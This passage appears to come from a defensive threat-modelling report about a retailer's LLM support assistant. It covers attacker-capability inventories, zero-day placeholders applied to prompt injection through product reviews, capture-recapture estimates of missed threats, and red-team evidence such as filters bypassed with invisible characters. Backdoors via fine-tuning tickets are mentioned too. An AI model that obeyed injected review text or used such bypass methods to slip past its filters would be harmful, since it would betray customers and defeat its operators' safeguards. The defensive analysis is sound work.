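| Asset | Attacker | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| A review | Its author | Make any change |
| The prompt that includes the review | The review's author | Contribute, without seeing the customer's question |
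| The assistant's answer | The review's author | Influence |
| The fine-tuning set | A customer who submits tickets | Contribute |

The team records what it assumes an attacker could already have done to assets from outside, such as the hosted model, and why it assumes this. The team may have reason to trust a well-known supplier more than an anonymous account on a model-sharing site.

Next, a program compares this inventory with a knowledge base that lists the minimum capabilities each attack requires. A backdoor attack, for instance, requires the ability to contribute to the training set and to make limited changes to the model's inputs in live use. The retailer's customers can submit tickets and type questions, so the program would suggest this attack. When someone adds an attack to the knowledge base, the program can repeat the comparison without a new analysis of the system.

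This makes catalogue updates easier to use, but the program still can't suggest an attack that is missing from the knowledge base. The inventory is more helpful for finding such attacks, because a reviewer who reads in it that strangers can contribute to the prompt can ask what they might do with that access, whether or not a record describes it.

The published matching procedure checks that someone can meet each of an attack's requirements, but not that the same attacker can meet them all. It could therefore suggest an attack that needs one capability only the retailer's staff have and another only the hosting company's engineers have. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend considering different attackers separately, so a tool should run the comparison once for each attacker. They illustrate the method with a document-retrieval system and a coding agent, but don't measure how many threats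 it finds or misses.

### Placeholders for unknown flaws

An attack graph normally contains only flaws that someone has recorded. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, add placeholders for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the defender doesn't yet know about. Since nobody can describe such a flaw in detail, the placeholder has only general conditions:

```text
Attacker gains the rights of Service on Target if
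  Attacker already has some access to Source, and
  Source can connect to Target, and
  Service runs on Target and accepts connections, and
  Service has an unknown flaw.
```

A similar placeholder lets an attacker who is already on a machine gain further rights there. The program then counts how many different unknown flaws an attacker would need:

```text
k = the smallest number of different unknown flaws
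    on any path to the goal
```

A flaw counts once, no matter how many times the attacker uses it. If k is 2, the network can withstand any single unknown flaw. Strictly speaking, that makes it "1-zero-day safe", although Wang and colleagues also call it 2-zero-day safe.

In the first example, a web server and an internal server run the same remote-login software, and a firewall stops outsiders from connecting to the internal server. There are no known flaws, so an ordinary attack graph shows no path to the internal server. But if outsiders can reach the web server's login service, an attacker can use one unknown flaw in the login software to enter the web server and then the internal one. If the web server accepts logins only from approved addresses, the attacker needs a second flaw, perhaps in the website. The restriction raises k from 1 to 2.

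The results aren't always intuitive. In another example, adding a backup server lowered k from 2 to 1, left it unchanged or raised it to 3, depending on where the server was in the network.

These placeholders cover network services, but the retailer could write a similar one for language models: if an attacker's text reaches a model with an unknown flaw, the attacker can make the model call any of its tools. The table applies this placeholder to the kettle review, assuming that each filter stops every known form of prompt injection.

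| Safeguards | What the attacker needs | Unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only known techniques | 0 |
| A filter on reviews | A way past the filter | 1 |
| Two filters built on the same model | One trick that may fool both | 1 |
| A filter, and an e-mail tool that writes only to the address on file | A way past the filter and a flaw in the address check | 2 |

These counts are for a single path. If one unknown flaw in the web front end would give an outsider the same customer data directly, k for the goal is at most 1, and adding more filters on reviews can't raise it.

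Wang and colleagues treat all unknown flaws as equally likely, which they acknowledge as a limitation. This is a poor assumption for the assistant, because a new wording that fools a filter may be much easier to find than a flaw in a few lines of code that check an address. A high k doesn't guarantee safety either, since the Stuxnet worm used four zero-day flaws. Calculating k exactly is also impractical for some large networks, though a program can efficiently check whether k exceeds a small fixed number. In *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues add that the original method assumes a complete attack graph.

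Other researchers simulate an attacker who has options the defender doesn't know about. *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (2023) adds to the graph a connection that only the attacker knows about. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) hides a random part of the graph from the defender, leaving, for example, 75% of the nodes visible, and finds that the defence does worse.

All these techniques place the unknown flaw in a graph that people have already built. The retailer can use them to trace where a flaw in the front end would lead, but not to find the spam-complaint threat, because the graph contains no mail providers.

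### Estimating the total from overlap

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. A team can do the same with two independent threat reviews. Suppose one review finds 20 threats to the support assistant, another finds 15, and 12 are in both lists:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

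threats seen = 20 + 15 − 12 = 23

The second review found 12 of the first review's 20 threats, or 60%. If its 15 threats are also 60% of all threats, there are 25 in total, and the two reviews together have missed two.

This calculation, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, requires the reviews to be independent. If both reviewers worked from the same catalogue, they would tend to find the same threats. With an overlap of 15, the estimate would be 20 × 15 / 15 = 20, the number of threats the reviewers found. The team would conclude that nothing was missing, even though both reviewers might have missed every threat outside the catalogue.

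The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrated on data and the other on tools, the overlap might be only 6 and the estimate would double to 50. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes such a case. A program searched for citations by label and by name, but authors need only one of the two, so few citations were in both lists and the estimate rose. False matches also inflated it. Before counting, a threat-modelling team should therefore remove suggestions that don't apply and pair threats that the two reviewers described in different words, since missed pairs lower the overlap.

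Even independent reviewers can produce a serious underestimate, because some threats are harder to find than others. Suppose the assistant has 20 easy threats, each of which a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones with a 10% chance. On average, each reviewer finds 20 threats and 16.4 are in both lists:

estimated total = 20 × 20 / 16.4 = 24.4

threats seen = 20 + 20 − 16.4 = 23.6

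The estimate suggests that about one threat is missing, when the true number is about 16.

### Lessons from software inspection

Software engineers have used the overlap between inspectors' findings to decide whether a document needs another inspection. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested several versions of this method on requirements documents that professionals at NASA had inspected. Two of the documents, for a cash machine and a parking garage, had 29 and 27 known defects, so the researchers could compare the estimates with actual totals. The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, they could be substantially too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough.

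Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that capture-recapture estimates were too low, which they attribute to assumptions that don't fully hold in software development. They improved the estimates with a correction based on past experience, but a team doing its first threat model would not have that experience.

For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its simplest form uses the number of items that only one person found. If four reviewers together find 23 threats, eight of which only one of them noticed, the estimate is:

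estimated total = 23 + 8 × (4 − 1) / 4 = 29

If many threats were each found by only one reviewer, that suggests others remain. But these counts give no evidence of threats that no reviewer could recognise. If all four reviewers learned about attacks from ATLAS, the jackknife will not correct for attacks missing from ATLAS.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations recommended this kind of jackknife, but that the field needed more practical experience. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the approach to crowdtesting, where many people test the same software, which suits the method better than having only two reviewers.

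None of these studies tested the method on threat models. Applying it to threats instead of defects is not straightforward, because reviewers can usually agree on whether two requirements contradict each other but may disagree about whether an attack is realistic or whether two descriptions refer to the same threat. To test the method directly, researchers could ask several people to list threats to the same system, estimate the total number of threats from their lists, and compare that estimate with the number found by a much more thorough search.

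A related method is to plant known defects and count how many the testers find. The retailer could put 10 weaknesses into a test copy of its assistant. If testers found 8 of them along with 12 genuine ones, the estimated number of genuine weaknesses would be 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Briand and colleagues mention a long-standing objection that planted defects are often easier to find than genuine ones, so this estimate also tends to be too low.

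With either method, an estimate well above the number of threats found is a good reason to keep looking. Some threats may still be missing when the two numbers match, especially if everyone used the same catalogue.

### Red teams, incident reports and updates

People or programs that attack the system in a red-team exercise can discover a weakness that no description of it mentions, such as an address check that doesn't work. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, summarise evidence for both automated and human testing:

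- One tool that generates new tests automatically revealed substantially more unsafe behaviour in language models than fixed sets of tests did.
- A set of Chinese tests exposed deep weaknesses that English ones had missed.
- In some tests of filters, attackers who used invisible characters or similar tricks got past them every time.
- Experience from red-teaming 100 generative AI products suggested that automation increases coverage but that people remain indispensable.

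This is good evidence that red teams find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, but weaker evidence that they find new kinds of threat. An automated tool that generates thousands of prompts is still searching for bad answers to prompts. It would not open mailboxes and file spam complaints unless someone had thought of that attack. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that manual testers can overlook attack routes and that measured success rates may not be reproducible. They recommend repeating the exercise, particularly after a major change to the system, so the retailer would need a new test after adding a refund tool.

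Incident reports and catalogue updates cover attacks that someone else has already found.

| Check | What it can add | Evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise | Weaknesses in this particular system | Studies of models, filters and deployed products | Attacks outside the testers' skills, time or permitted scope |
| Incident reports | Attacks that have worked elsewhere but may not be in a catalogue yet | MITRE's OpenClaw investigation led to seven new techniques | Attacks that victims did not notice or report |
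| Scheduled catalogue updates | Published attacks that editors have encoded | ATLAS gained about 58 entries in eight months | Anything unpublished or still waiting for an editor |

The OpenClaw techniques were new only to ATLAS, which suggests that incident reports can get attacks into a tool sooner but won't always reveal unprecedented ones. Updates take the least work of the three checks, and a team can schedule them monthly to match MITRE's releases. After each download, the program still has to compare the new entries with the current system.

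No combination of these methods can guarantee a complete list of threats. Mauri and Damiani consider it infeasible to list every way a machine-learning system could fail, and recommend updating the analysis as the system and the research change. Estimating what is missing doesn't solve this, because the estimate is based on threats that people have already found.

The retailer can still reduce the harm from attacks it hasn't thought of. Limiting the e-mail tool to the address on file would help no matter how an attacker tricked the model, as long as ordinary code enforced the limit. Sending security warnings through a separate mail service would make spam complaints about the assistant's messages less likely to affect those warnings.
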